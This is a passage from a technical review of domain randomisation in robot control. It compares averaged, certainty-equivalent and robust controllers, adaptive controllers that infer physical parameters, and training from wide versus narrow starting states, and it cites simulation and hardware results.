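The proof compares both the averaged gain and the true system's best gain with the best gain for a system drawn at random from the training distribution. The averaged gain has the lowest average cost, so its average regret is at most that of a gain designed for the centre, which is about tr(VH). The random system's best gain is also close to the true system's, with an average cost-weighted squared distance of about tr(VH) plus a term for estimation error. Combining the two squared distances at most doubles each, so the width enters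 the bound as 4 tr(VH). Lemma 1 gives the factor as 2 and its proof in the appendix gives 4, but the scaling is the same.

This is an upper limit, and the actual loss can be much lower. In the cart example with a small width, the average loss over the whole range is about w²/3, which has the form of tr(VH) with a sensitivity of 1, but the loss on the machine at the centre is only about w⁴/9. At w = 0.3, these are 0.03 and 0.001. The same happens for any smooth problem when the mean of the distribution is the true system, because the systems on either side shift the gain in opposite directions and, to first order, their effects cancel. A modest range centred on a good estimate should therefore add less loss than the lemma allows.

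### Letting the data set the width

The distribution that minimises the bound in Lemma 1 has zero width, which is certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues reject it because they want protection when data are scarce. They choose the widest distribution that does not spoil the result when data are plentiful, which is a uniform distribution over the same ellipsoid as in the robust design.

The ellipsoid shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of experiments halves the width in every direction. The variance then falls as 1/N, as fast as the price of the imperfect estimate. Theorem 1 combines the two and bounds the excess cost by

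$$\frac{40\,\big(1+\log(2/\delta)/d\big)\,\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}$$

plus the same smaller terms, where d is the number of unknown parameters and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Certainty equivalence reaches the same rate, but its bound has a 4 in place of the 40 and no logarithm in this term, so the guarantee for averaging is at least ten times weaker. These constants come from the proofs and do not measure how the designs actually compare.

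For the worst-case design, the leading term is proportional to d times the largest singular value of HF⁻¹ rather than to the trace. This can be nearly d times larger than the trace when one direction matters far more than the others. Fujinami and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no better proof would remove this disadvantage, because the worst-case design always prepares for an error in the most damaging direction.

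Each guarantee holds only after a minimum number of experiments, called the burn-in time. The table lists the factors that differ between the three designs. P is the matrix that determines the best achievable cost on the true system, and r is how far the parameters can vary before a single gain, chosen as the best one for some system in the region, can no longer stabilise them all. The last column uses the runaway example with a = 1.05, where P = 112.

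| Design | Leading term | Burn-in factor | Runaway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the estimate | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Average over the ellipsoid | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ × max(1, ‖B‖)¹⁶ | about 4 × 10²² |
| Guard against the worst case | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² | about 2 × 10⁸ |

A system with one state can be controlled with far fewer than 10²⁰ experiments. These conditions are sufficient for the proofs but not necessary for the designs to work, and only the differences between them are informative. The robust design has a much shorter burn-in because it needs only one gain that works across the ellipsoid. In the runaway example, general theory guarantees such a gain for an r of only 2 × 10⁻¹³, but Fujinami and colleagues show directly that r can be 0.75.

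Their conjecture that averaging also needs fewer experiments than certainty equivalence remains unproved because, with a wide distribution, they could not rule out that the averaged gain does well on other systems but has a very high cost near the true one. The same weakness is why the bound in Chen and colleagues' theorem divides by a small probability.

### Testing the three designs

Fujinami and colleagues tested the predictions on a simulated system with three states and three commands, whose states grow by about 1% per step without control. The objective penalises commands a thousand times more than errors in the state, so the best gain corrects the drift only slowly, and a small error in the estimate can leave the system unstable. They repeated the estimation and design 500 times for different amounts of data. In the median run, averaging and robust control stabilised the system with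 fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, averaging improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. They designed the robust controller for only 30 systems sampled from the ellipsoid, so it approximated the design in the theorem.

They also simulated a nonlinear system, a pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity. The controllers planned a sequence of commands and replanned as the pendulum moved, rather than applying a fixed gain. One planner used the estimated parameters, and the other minimised the average cost over 15 systems drawn from a sphere around the estimate, whose radius shrank in proportion to 1/N. Over 100 random seeds, the averaging planner had a lower cost when data were scarce, and with more data the two improved at the same rate. Fujinami and colleagues explain that a planner that relies on a poor estimate may underestimate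 the effort needed to keep the pendulum up, while the averaging planner chooses commands to keep all 15 up, so the more cautious controller pushes harder, as in the runaway example.

The theorem is much narrower than the experiments. In the runaway example, Lemma 1 requires a training range no wider than about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and the range from 0.95 to 1.07 is more than 500 billion times wider. The theorem also assumes linear systems, a controller that sees the full state, and a true system that the model can represent. Fujinami and colleagues note that practitioners credit domain randomisation with handling effects the simulator leaves out, but their analysis does not cover those effects.

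### Finding the compromise, and trying it on a real pendulum

The theorem also assumes that the engineer can find the gain with the best average. This is harder than finding the best gain for a single system, because the averaged cost can lack the structure that guarantees gradient descent will succeed. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent still finds the best gain if the systems have only tiny differences. In the paper's numerical experiments, gradient descent failed only when no single gain could stabilise every system.

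*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) uses a different method, in which the compromise is a weighted average. At each step, it calculates the change in gain for each sampled system separately, then averages the changes. Systems whose state varies more under the current gain get more weight. These weights are the matrix version of the b² weights for the cart. The method takes only a small step towards the combined gain, to keep every sampled system stable, and it needs a starting gain that already stabilises them all.

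In the policy-gradient paper, Fujinami and colleagues also tested the averaged gain on a real machine, a small rotating arm with a pendulum on its end. The pendulum's true mass was 0.024 and its length 0.129. They deliberately used poor estimates of 0.05 and 0.2, and randomised the mass from 0.02 to 0.08 and the length from 0.1 to 0.3. All four numbers in the averaged gain were 11% to 29% larger than in the gain designed for the estimates. In each trial, a separate controller swung the pendulum up, and the gain took over once the pendulum was within 20 degrees of upright. A trial succeeded if the pendulum stayed up for 10 seconds while the arm stayed within 90 degrees of its centre.

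The averaged gain succeeded in nine of ten trials, and in the tenth it held the pendulum up but let the arm wander. The gain designed for the estimates never succeeded. It let the arm wander in nine trials and dropped the pendulum in the other. The real pendulum's mass and length were inside the training range but close to its lower edge, so the comparison shows that averaging did better than a gain designed for poor estimates. Fujinami and colleagues did not report trials with a gain designed for the true mass and length, which would have measured the averaged gain's regret.

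## Controllers that measure or infer the physical parameters

A controller that receives or infers a machine's physical parameters can adjust to that machine instead of using one compromise for every machine in the training distribution. Engineers can measure the parameters and feed them to the controller as extra inputs, train a second network to estimate them while the machine runs, or give the controller memory so that it can infer them itself. However, a controller that has to infer the parameters sends its first commands before it has any data about the machine.

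### A motor that may be wired backwards

The cart in the previous section moved from x to x' = x + bu, with a cost equal to the squared position after the step. Now let b be either +1, for a normal motor, or −1, for a motor that someone has wired backwards. The simulator draws each half the time, and the cart starts at x = 1. With a static gain k, the average cost of the first step is

$$\tfrac12(1-k)^2+\tfrac12(1+k)^2=1+k^2.$$

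The best gain is zero. Longer trials don't change this, because the average cost at step t is ½(1−k)²ᵗ + ½(1+k)²ᵗ, which is never below 1. The cart stays where it is and pays 1 at every step, or 200 over a trial of 200 steps. (If every trial started at exactly 1, a static rule with no fixed gain could do better, because a cart at 2 can only have got there by a wrong push. Varying the starting position removes that clue.)

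A controller with memory can push the cart by a tiny amount, say 0.01 towards zero, and see whether it arrives at 0.99 or 1.01. The result reveals the sign of b, so the second command can put the cart exactly on zero, for a total cost of about 1. A specialist for normal motors reaches zero with its first command, at zero cost. The adaptive controller's regret on normal motors is therefore about 1 however long the trial lasts, while the static controller's regret grows by 1 with every step.

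Sensor noise might hide which way a push of 0.01 moved the cart, so the controller would have to push harder or more often. If the systems are nearly alike, the loss can grow with the length of the trial, as in the lower bound of Chen and colleagues.

### Parameters as an input

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, trained a network, which they call a universal policy, that receives the physical parameters along with the state. The simulator supplies the true parameter values during training. They first tried training separate controllers for different parameter values and fitting a single network to all of them. That network generalised poorly, because a small change in a parameter sometimes required a very different way of doing the task.

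The true parameter values are not available outside the simulator, so Yu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate them from the last three states and commands, a method they call online system identification. The first version performed much worse than the universal policy with true values because the estimator had been trained only on trials in which the policy received the correct parameters. When the estimator made an error, the policy sent unsuitable commands, the machine moved in ways that were absent from the estimator's training data, and the next estimate was worse. Yu and colleagues then collected trials in which the policy acted on the estimator's output, and retrained the estimator on those too, with the true parameters as targets. After three to five rounds, the two networks together performed nearly as well as the policy with true values.

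Yu and colleagues tested the universal policy and its estimator on four simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum with an unknown centre of mass, throwing a block of unknown mass to a height of 2 metres, hopping on one leg over ground of unknown friction, and swinging up a pole on a cart. In the last task, the pole's length varied from 0.2 to 0.8 metres and the weight on its tip from 0.1 to 1 kilogram. The hopper did well only for friction between 0.6 and 1.0, although its training range started at 0.3. An accurate estimate did not help there, because the universal policy had not learned to hop on slippery ground. On poles longer and heavier than any in training, the policy did better with the estimator than with the true values. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator was in effect switching between behaviours the policy had already learned.

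A controller that takes physical parameters as inputs can fail when their values are wrong. *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC* (2024) reports tests of such a controller, a neural network, on two real cart-poles, one commercial and one home-made. The controller reliably swung up both poles when it used values identified from each machine's own recordings, but it failed on both machines with nominal values. When it used the commercial machine's values on the home-made one, the pole spun without stopping or the cart exceeded its limits.

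### Estimating only what affects the command

Yu and colleagues never estimated more than four parameters at once, and they list estimating more as an unsolved problem. Many parameters are hard to identify separately. For example, a heavier robot with stronger motors may move just like a lighter one with weaker motors, in which case the two can't be distinguished from recordings of their movement. The controller doesn't need to distinguish them, since the same commands work for both.

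*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach on a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. It describes the robot's situation with 17 numbers, including payload, the strength of each motor, friction and ground height. One network compresses these into eight numbers, which a walking controller uses together with the state. Reinforcement learning trains both networks at once, so the eight numbers come to encode whatever helps the robot walk. In a second stage, an adaptation module learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and commands. As in Yu and colleagues' method, the training data comes from trials in which the controller uses the module's own estimates. Engineers call this a teacher-student arrangement. The teacher has information that only a simulator can provide, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output from what the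 robot can sense.

The table shows how often each version succeeded in simulation, averaged over three training runs with 1,000 trials each.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Eight numbers computed from the true parameters | 76.2% |
| Eight numbers estimated from recent history | 73.5% |
| Static controller trained on the same ranges | 62.4% |
| Explicit estimate of the physical parameters | 56.5% |
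| Walking controller without its adaptation module | 52.1% |

The static controller scored 13.8 percentage points lower than the version given the true parameters, and estimating the eight numbers closed about four-fifths of that gap. Estimating the physical parameters themselves gave worse results than ignoring them. The simulator redrew the parameters during the trials, on average every 2.5 seconds in training and every second in testing, which favours quick adaptation.

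The test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges (payloads went up to 7 kilograms in testing and 6 in training), so these figures don't measure the loss on a narrower test. On the real robot, the adaptive controller carried loads of up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate. Without the module, the robot rarely fell, but it stopped moving forward when the load exceeded 8 kilograms. This is the kind of conservative behaviour described in the previous section, though Kumar and colleagues ran only five trials per condition.

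### Memory inside the controller

The estimator can also be part of the controller. A recurrent network has a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at every step from the latest measurements. If estimating the mass or friction raises the return, training can produce a hidden state that encodes these estimates, even if the training objective doesn't explicitly reward accurate estimates.

Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, compared recurrent and memoryless networks of about the same size on Cassie, a two-legged robot. They trained ten of each on the nominal system and ten of each with 61 randomised parameters. The largest change moved the pelvis's centre of mass by up to 25 centimetres in one direction. They then tested the networks in simulation on ten systems drawn from the same ranges. The table gives the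 average time, in seconds, that the robot kept walking, with every trial cut off at 40.

| Training | Recurrent, simulation | Memoryless, simulation | Recurrent, real robot | Memoryless, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal system only | 23.5 | 14.8 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| 61 parameters randomised | 40.0 | 22.1 | 40.0 | Not tested |

Memory alone brought no benefit on the real robot. The recurrent networks trained on one system earned much higher rewards in simulation, and Siekmann and colleagues conclude that these networks had overfitted to the simulator's physics. Randomisation fixed this, producing ten recurrent controllers that worked. The memoryless networks trained with the same randomisation shook so badly that the team judged them too risky to test on the robot, a problem they attribute to the wide randomisation ranges.

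They also trained another network to predict the physical parameters from the hidden state. Its average error for the pelvis's centre of mass was 31% when the controller had trained with randomisation and 62% when it had not. Randomisation made no difference for most of the other parameters. They think joint mass and damping were not important enough to infer, and that the controllers learned to tolerate variation in them instead.

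In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used a much wider training distribution to train one controller for nearly any four-rotor drone. They drew 1,000 simulated drones with masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms and maximum thrust from 1.5 to 5 times the drone's weight. The simulator derived each drone's size from its mass, and its resistance to turning from its thrust and size, so that every drone could be built in reality. They first tried to train a single recurrent network on all 1,000 drones by reinforcement learning, but saw no sign of convergence.

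Eschmann and colleagues instead trained a separate teacher for each drone, which took about 34 hours on a laptop. A recurrent student with only 2,084 weights then flew each simulated drone without access to its parameters and learned to match the commands of that drone's teacher. This took 1.9 hours. Fitting one network to many separate controllers resembles the approach that had failed for Yu and colleagues, but Eschmann and colleagues' student had memory and trained on its own flights. The teachers may also have been more alike, since they all started from the same random seed and learned to fly to a point.

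The student flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On one, a small drone called the Crazyflie, it followed a fast figure of eight with an average error of 0.19 metres, against 0.17 for an earlier controller trained for that drone alone. Counting only horizontal error, the figures were 0.19 and 0.15 metres. The regret is small for such a wide training distribution, but it was measured on only one type of drone, and the two controllers also differed in training method.

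A linear formula applied to the student's hidden state explained about 95% of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio between drones, and the estimate improved during the flight. The dependence on history also caused problems. On some drones the velocity readings arrived late, and the drone bobbed up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They attribute it to the student's reliance on changes in velocity to infer the effects of its commands. A sudden jump in the target's speed would mislead the student too, because it receives only its error relative to the target, and a jump in that error looks like the effect of impossibly strong motors. The researchers therefore used moving targets in half of the training trials.

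A student trained to copy teachers may never learn which system it is controlling, as the cart with the unknown sign shows. From a start at 1, the teacher for normal motors sends −1 and the teacher for reversed motors sends +1. A student that minimises its squared error learns to send their average, zero. The cart then doesn't move, so the history contains no evidence of the sign, and the student keeps sending zero. It does as badly as the static controller, even though it has a memory. The teachers never demonstrate a probing action because they don't need one. In practice, a small training error would move the cart and reveal the sign. Drones avoid the problem because every teacher has to push against gravity, so the student gets evidence about its motors as soon as it takes off.

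### Starting from the wrong prior

An adaptive controller's first commands depend on which systems were common in training. This is its prior, and for a narrower test it is the wrong one. Suppose that a share p of the training motors are normal. The controller's first command is −kx, and its average cost is

$$p(1-k)^2+(1-p)(1+k)^2=1-2(2p-1)k+k^2,$$

which is smallest at k = 2p − 1. Any push reveals the sign, so later steps cost nothing whatever the first gain was. The first step then costs 4(1−p)² on a normal motor and 4p² on a reversed one.

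| Normal motors in training | First gain | Cost on a normal motor | Cost on a reversed motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| 50% | almost 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 3.92 |

When the test contains only normal motors, a controller trained on 90% normal motors loses almost nothing. A controller trained on 10% normal motors loses more than three times as much as one that barely moves at first. None of these losses grows with the length of the trial.

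The cart whose motor strength ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 behaves the same way. The best first gain for a controller with memory is still the compromise of 0.787, which gives a loss of 0.045 on the nominal motor. After one step, the controller can calculate the motor strength exactly. If something then repeatedly knocks the cart back to 1, a hundred times in all, the static generalist's total loss is about 4.7, while the adaptive controller's is still 0.045.

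Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bounded the cost of a wrong prior for Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws one candidate system from its current beliefs and acts as if that candidate were the real one. Over H steps, the method earns at most

$$2H^2\,\varepsilon\,B$$

less than it would with the right prior. B is the largest difference in average reward between two actions, and ε is the total variation distance between the two priors, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In the worst case the bound is tight apart from a constant, and Simchowitz and colleagues extend it to general sequential problems with hidden states.

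The loss can never exceed HB, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2H), or 0.0025 for a 200-step trial. A uniform training range twice as wide as the test range in a single parameter already gives an ε of 0.5. The theorem is therefore useful only when the training distribution is at most slightly off, and not when it is much too wide. Over a very long trial the prior matters less, as long as it gives the real system some probability.

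Training can also shift the prior unintentionally. Many engineers use a curriculum, which picks the training systems that the controller can currently learn most from. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the resulting mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. They show that if the training and test distributions cover the same systems, the shift changes the best decision only where the controller's history leaves a parameter uncertain. For example, the cart's first push reveals whether its motor is reversed, so the share of reversed motors in training no longer matters after that.

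Their example of lasting uncertainty is black ice. A car can't see the ice ahead, so its best speed depends on how common ice is. A curriculum that concentrates on icy roads could produce a car that drives too slowly in good weather. In a simpler task, the controller crosses several rooms and then makes a single choice between an apple and a banana, only one of which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana gives an average reward of 3.0, against 2.1 for the apple. If the curriculum made the apple correct in more than 77% of trials, the controller would learn to choose the apple and average 0.9 less per trial at the original odds. Memory would not help, because the controller finds out which fruit was correct only after choosing.

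Jiang and colleagues then trained simulated racing cars on tracks where, on average, about 6% of the surface was icy. They tested the cars on longer tracks, modelled on Formula 1 circuits, with ice at the same rate. Scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random draws from the true distribution | 581 |
| Curriculum over tracks and ice | 543 |
| Curriculum over tracks, ice drawn at its true rate | 618 |
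| Curriculum over tracks and ice, with corrected updates | 616 |

The plain curriculum did worst because the cars had trained with ice at less than its true rate. The curriculum favoured tracks with high estimated regret, and these were mostly free of ice because cars score higher there.

The corrected version lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but changes what the controller learns from them. At each step, a second simulator resamples the hidden ice from its true probability given everything the car has experienced so far, and the controller learns from the resulting reward and next state. The method needs the true distribution and a simulator that can restart from any state. An engineer who trains on a wide range because the real friction is unknown doesn't have that distribution.

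### When memory does not pay

In some tasks, the controller doesn't need to infer the physical parameters. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) points out that in the simple cart-pole, changing the pole's mass or length doesn't change the best action. If the pole is falling to the left, the cart should go left. Memory can matter in a harder version of the task. In *A-NC* (2025), Paluch, Bolli and colleagues trained recurrent networks to control systems whose parameters change and can't be measured directly. The networks did better than model-predictive control, which plans ahead with an explicit model, when that model lacked the parameters it needed.

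A long history can make a controller worse when the current measurements are enough. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) reports that, on robot-arm tasks learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, a network that received 120 past steps did significantly worse than versions that received 16 or none. Adding a gate that can switch the memory off avoided the drop. *RecallFlow* (2026) reports that, on the same set of tasks, a long history lowered the success rate of a standard imitation method below that of its memoryless version. These networks use memory to recall events, such as where an object was, so the results bear only indirectly on inferring masses and friction. They do show that training doesn't reliably teach a network to ignore inputs it doesn't need.

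In other experiments, giving the controller a history helped. *VIRAL* (2025) compared controllers for a humanoid robot that walks and handles objects using camera images. Those with a history consistently outperformed the one that saw a single step, and longer histories improved performance further.

Some of the disappointing results arise because controllers with memory are hard to train. Eschmann and colleagues could not get a recurrent network to learn directly from rewards, and Kumar and colleagues got unnatural gaits and poor performance when they fed the history straight into the walking controller. Both groups succeeded when they first used reinforcement learning with known parameters, then supervised learning from history. Siekmann and colleagues did train recurrent networks directly, but each took about sixteen hours, compared with six for a memoryless network trained for the same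 number of simulated steps. Comparisons that give both kinds the same short training time therefore put recurrent networks at a disadvantage. In the benchmark of Packer and colleagues, RL², a method that trains a recurrent network across many systems, did not beat the ordinary algorithms. In drone racing, extra inputs meant to help the controller adapt brought no gain.

In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning*, Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni (2025) made a small comparison of controllers trained in simulation to shorten laser pulses when one physical parameter, nominally 2, was uncertain. At a test value of 2.08, close to nominal, a controller trained only on the nominal value reached 83.8% of the maximum intensity. A memoryless controller trained on values from 1.5 to 2.5 reached 80.4%, about three points less. A third controller, trained on the same range with a history of five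 states, reached 86.1%, but the network that evaluated its actions during training also received the true parameter. The paper does not test these two changes separately, and its success rates don't fully agree with its intensity figures, so the comparison is weak evidence that memory produced the gain.

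## Wide and narrow starting states

A static controller gets no measurement of mass or friction, so training it on many machines forces a compromise. It does get the state at every step, including the first, so it can send different commands from different starts. One controller can therefore be the best from every start at once, a well-known result that Kakade and Langford (2002) build on in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. (If trials have a fixed length, the controller may also need to know how much time is left.)

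A controller trained on a wide range of starting states can in principle match one trained only on a narrow part of that range. In practice, widening the range changes which states the controller trains on, makes learning harder and requires more of the network.

### When wide starts force a compromise

Take the cart again, with a motor of known strength 1. Suppose the track slopes down on both sides of zero, so that a cart at x rolls a further x³ outwards in each step:

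$$x' = x + x^3 + u.$$

The command u = −x − x³ puts the cart on zero from every start. A controller that can only send u = −kx can't produce this command, so it has to compromise. If the starts are uniform between −w and w, the gain with the lowest average squared position after one step is

$$k = 1+\frac{3w^2}{5}.$$

The best gain is 1.006 for starts within 0.1 of zero (the specialist) and 1.6 for starts within 1 (the generalist). From a start at 0.1, the specialist leaves the cart at 0.0004, while the generalist overshoots to −0.059. From a start at 1, the specialist hardly moves the cart, leaving it at 0.994, while the generalist gets it to 0.4. If we add a second adjustable number, so that the controller sends u = −kx − mx³, training on any width gives k = m = 1, and the generalist has no regret anywhere.

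Kakade and Langford warn that, within a restricted class of controllers, the one that does best from a wide range of starting states may do badly from those that matter. A large enough network removes this compromise, but not a compromise over physical parameters.

### Controllers that learn a single path

The standard benchmark tasks for simulated robots begin nearly every trial in the same posture. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained controllers on six of these tasks, moving bodies from a swimmer to a humanoid forwards. The controllers matched published scores but worked only in states near their usual path. The walker walked well from an upright start but fell after a small push and couldn't get up again. The swimmer couldn't turn back after its heading changed.

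Rajeswaran and colleagues then widened the range of starting states. The walker began some trials lying on the ground, and the swimmer and a four-legged "ant" began facing random directions. They also removed the rules that end a trial early, changed the rewards accordingly, and made some robots heavier or weaker.

In the test, every controller started from the same position and velocity, was disturbed, and was scored on how far it travelled. The walker and a one-legged hopper were pushed for half a second, and the swimmer was turned by up to 90 degrees. Training had included no such disturbances. Controllers trained from diverse starts did best. Letting fallen robots continue their trials doesn't explain the gain, because controllers that also trained without early endings, but from near-identical starts, did worse.

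In the same experiments, a purely linear controller scored 5,234 on the standard walker task, close to a neural network's 5,594. On the modified task, the linear controller still learned to get up and move forwards, but its gait was less efficient than that of a neural network or a controller with 500 fixed nonlinear features.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player scores by tracing the lines of a grid. Every game starts identically. When a single line segment was filled in before the game began, the trained agent's reward fell to about a tenth, even though the change left the player slightly closer to finishing. Moving the player's starting position was just as damaging. The new positions weren't much harder in themselves, since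 an agent trained with random starting positions earned 90% of the normal reward.

Halving the size of some of the network's layers and stopping training early each made the agent cope slightly better with altered starts. Varying the start of the training games helped most. An agent that took 50 random actions at the start of every training game scored nearly twice as much as the original agent from altered starts, and it beat the original in every condition. If those conditions include the unmodified game, which served as a control, training on wider starts did not lower its score there.

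### Narrow training on wider tests

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied only the width of the starting states. They used the TD3 algorithm to train controllers for four simulated robots: the ant, the hopper, a two-legged walker, and HalfCheetah, a flat running body with two legs. They averaged the results over ten runs. At the start of each trial, the simulator drew every joint angle uniformly from a fraction κ of the joint's full range, so κ = 0 gives one fixed posture and κ = 1 allows any posture the joints can reach. The table compares controllers trained at the test width with those trained only on narrow starts.

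| Robot | Width of test starts (κ) | Return, trained at the same width | Return, trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0 | 3,422 | Same controller |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,808 | Same controller |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Hopper | 0 | 2,300 | Same controller |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 |
| Walker | 0 | 2,459 | Same controller |
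| Walker | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker | 0.6 | 1,497 | 131 |
| Walker | 1 | 585 | 10 |

The walker trained on narrow starts performs much worse on wider ones. At a width of 0.3, it earns about three-quarters less than a walker earns from the fixed posture, while a controller trained at that width earns only 4% less. At 0.6, the narrow-trained walker earns less than a tenth of the return of a controller trained at that width.

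HalfCheetah is the exception. At full width, its narrow-trained controller scores slightly higher than the one trained on wide starts. Reda and colleagues think that HalfCheetah and the ant are insensitive to the starting state because they are stable on the ground. Wherever they begin, they soon settle into similar states, which the controller has met in training. This explanation fits HalfCheetah better than the ant, whose narrow-trained controller gets only about half the matched return.

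These results measure what narrow training costs on a wide test. They don't measure the reverse, because Reda and colleagues didn't test any wide-trained controller on narrow starts. The matched walker's return falls from 2,459 to 585 as the starts widen, but some of that fall would happen to any controller, since a walker that begins with its legs in an awkward position has to recover before it can walk. Reda and colleagues also found that wide starts slowed learning for most of the robots, so a wide-trained walker may well have lost something on its ordinary posture too. (They report identical Hopper figures for widths of 0.5 and 1, probably by mistake, so the hopper's results are hard to interpret beyond 0.4.)

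### The mismatch coefficient

Kakade and Langford's theory treats the distribution of training starts, p, and the distribution of test starts, q, as separate choices. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1. With this weighting, d*(s) is the share of its time that the best controller spends in state s when it starts from q.

For a trained controller π, let g(s) be the gain in return from sending the best possible command once in state s and then going back to π. This gain is never negative. Let ε be its average over the states that π visits when it starts from p. Training aims to make ε small. The regret of π on the test starts then satisfies

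$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\,g(s)\;\le\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{p(s)}\Big)\,\varepsilon .$$

The first inequality holds because the regret is the sum of what π loses along the best controller's route by sending a different command. The second follows from multiplying and dividing by a density, as in the density-ratio bound for physical parameters, and from the fact that π spends at least a share 1 − γ of its weighted time in its starting states.

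Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call the ratio in brackets the distribution mismatch coefficient. Its numerator is the share of time the best controller spends in each state on its route from the test starts, so the training starts should cover the whole route. For example, the route might have 50 states, with the best controller spending equal time in each.

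| Training starts, drawn uniformly | Mismatch coefficient |
|---|---|
| The first state of the route only | Infinite |
| The 50 states of the route | 1 |
| 500 states that include the route | 10 |
| 5,000 states that include the route | 100 |

Training only from the starting state used in the test gives the worst coefficient, infinity. The bound then guarantees nothing, because the controller may never reach the later states by itself, though training can still succeed. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states with a goal at one end, where two of the three commands lead away from the goal. A controller that starts at the far end and picks commands at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it does, it has no evidence that any command is better than another.

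Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for exact gradients, which have no sampling error. In a chain of about 600 states, a large set of controllers have a gradient smaller than 10⁻⁷¹ even though their return is at least 75 below the best possible. Training from the far end would hardly change such a controller. Starting some trials near the goal solves the problem, because those trials reach the reward quickly and the controller can then learn the earlier states from the later ones.

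Spreading the starting states far beyond the route can also lengthen training. For plain gradient ascent, Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of training steps by an expression that grows with the square of the mismatch coefficient. Going from 500 starting states to 5,000 therefore raises the bound a hundredfold. As with physical parameters, the effect of extra width multiplies across dimensions, so doubling the spread of all 12 numbers in a drone's state makes the coefficient 4,096 times larger.

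This penalty depends on the training method and on the network. The natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the controller's behaviour. With exact gradients and a separate entry for every state, its bound doesn't contain the mismatch coefficient. For controllers built from a limited set of features, the bound does contain the coefficient, but it multiplies only the error left because the features can't fit the values of the commands exactly. A second factor multiplies the error from limited data. If the features can fit everything, the first error is zero and the coefficient drops out, just as the cart's compromise disappeared when the controller got its cubic term.

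### Starting part-way through a task

Kakade and Langford suggest choosing starting states using prior knowledge of which states a good controller tends to visit. Roboticists now do this for tasks with many stages, such as reaching for a part, gripping it, carrying it and fitting it into place. Some training trials begin at later stages, so training covers a wider range of starting states than real use, when the task always begins with the part lying somewhere on the table.

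*VIRAL*, the humanoid robot project, took such starts from recordings of a person operating the robot remotely, and reports that training without them gave a much worse final controller. However, it compares success rates during training, and part of the difference may arise because trials that begin near the end of the task may be easier to complete.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, generate the starts automatically. They compute 1,000 possible grips on the object. Their simulator then draws trials from four sets of starts:

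- the object on the table and the gripper anywhere in the workspace
- the gripper close to one of the computed grips
- the object already gripped in mid-air
- the object partly assembled, which they produce by shaking it loose from its final position

The method trains from varied starting states, without demonstrations or a planned order of difficulty. The paper reports that ordinary training stops improving with more computing because it keeps returning to the same narrow set of states, while training from varied starts continues to improve. The controller doesn't have to use every kind of start. In one task, it learned to flip a drawer and push it into a cabinet without ever holding it firmly.

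*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) points out that uniform draws waste many trials on configurations that the controller has already mastered or can't yet attempt. Its method, success-guided sampling, records the last 100 results for each configuration in a fixed set (32,768 for assembly tasks) and favours those with a middling success rate. With the assembly settings, the simulator draws a configuration that succeeds half the time about seven times as often as one that always succeeds or always fails.

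That modest reweighting made a large difference on the hardest task, in which a robot arm screws a nut onto a bolt through about six and a half turns. With about a million simulated robots in parallel, the success rate was 70% with guided draws and 6% with uniform ones. On the easier task of inserting a rod into a hole, uniform draws failed completely with about 32,000 parallel simulations, but both methods reached about 98% with 256,000. More computing can make up for wasteful starts when the task is easy enough. The configurations also differ in target position and, in the walking experiments, in terrain, so the results don't reflect starting states alone. The test trials came from the same wide distribution as the training trials, so they don't show how the controllers compare with specialists on a narrower one.

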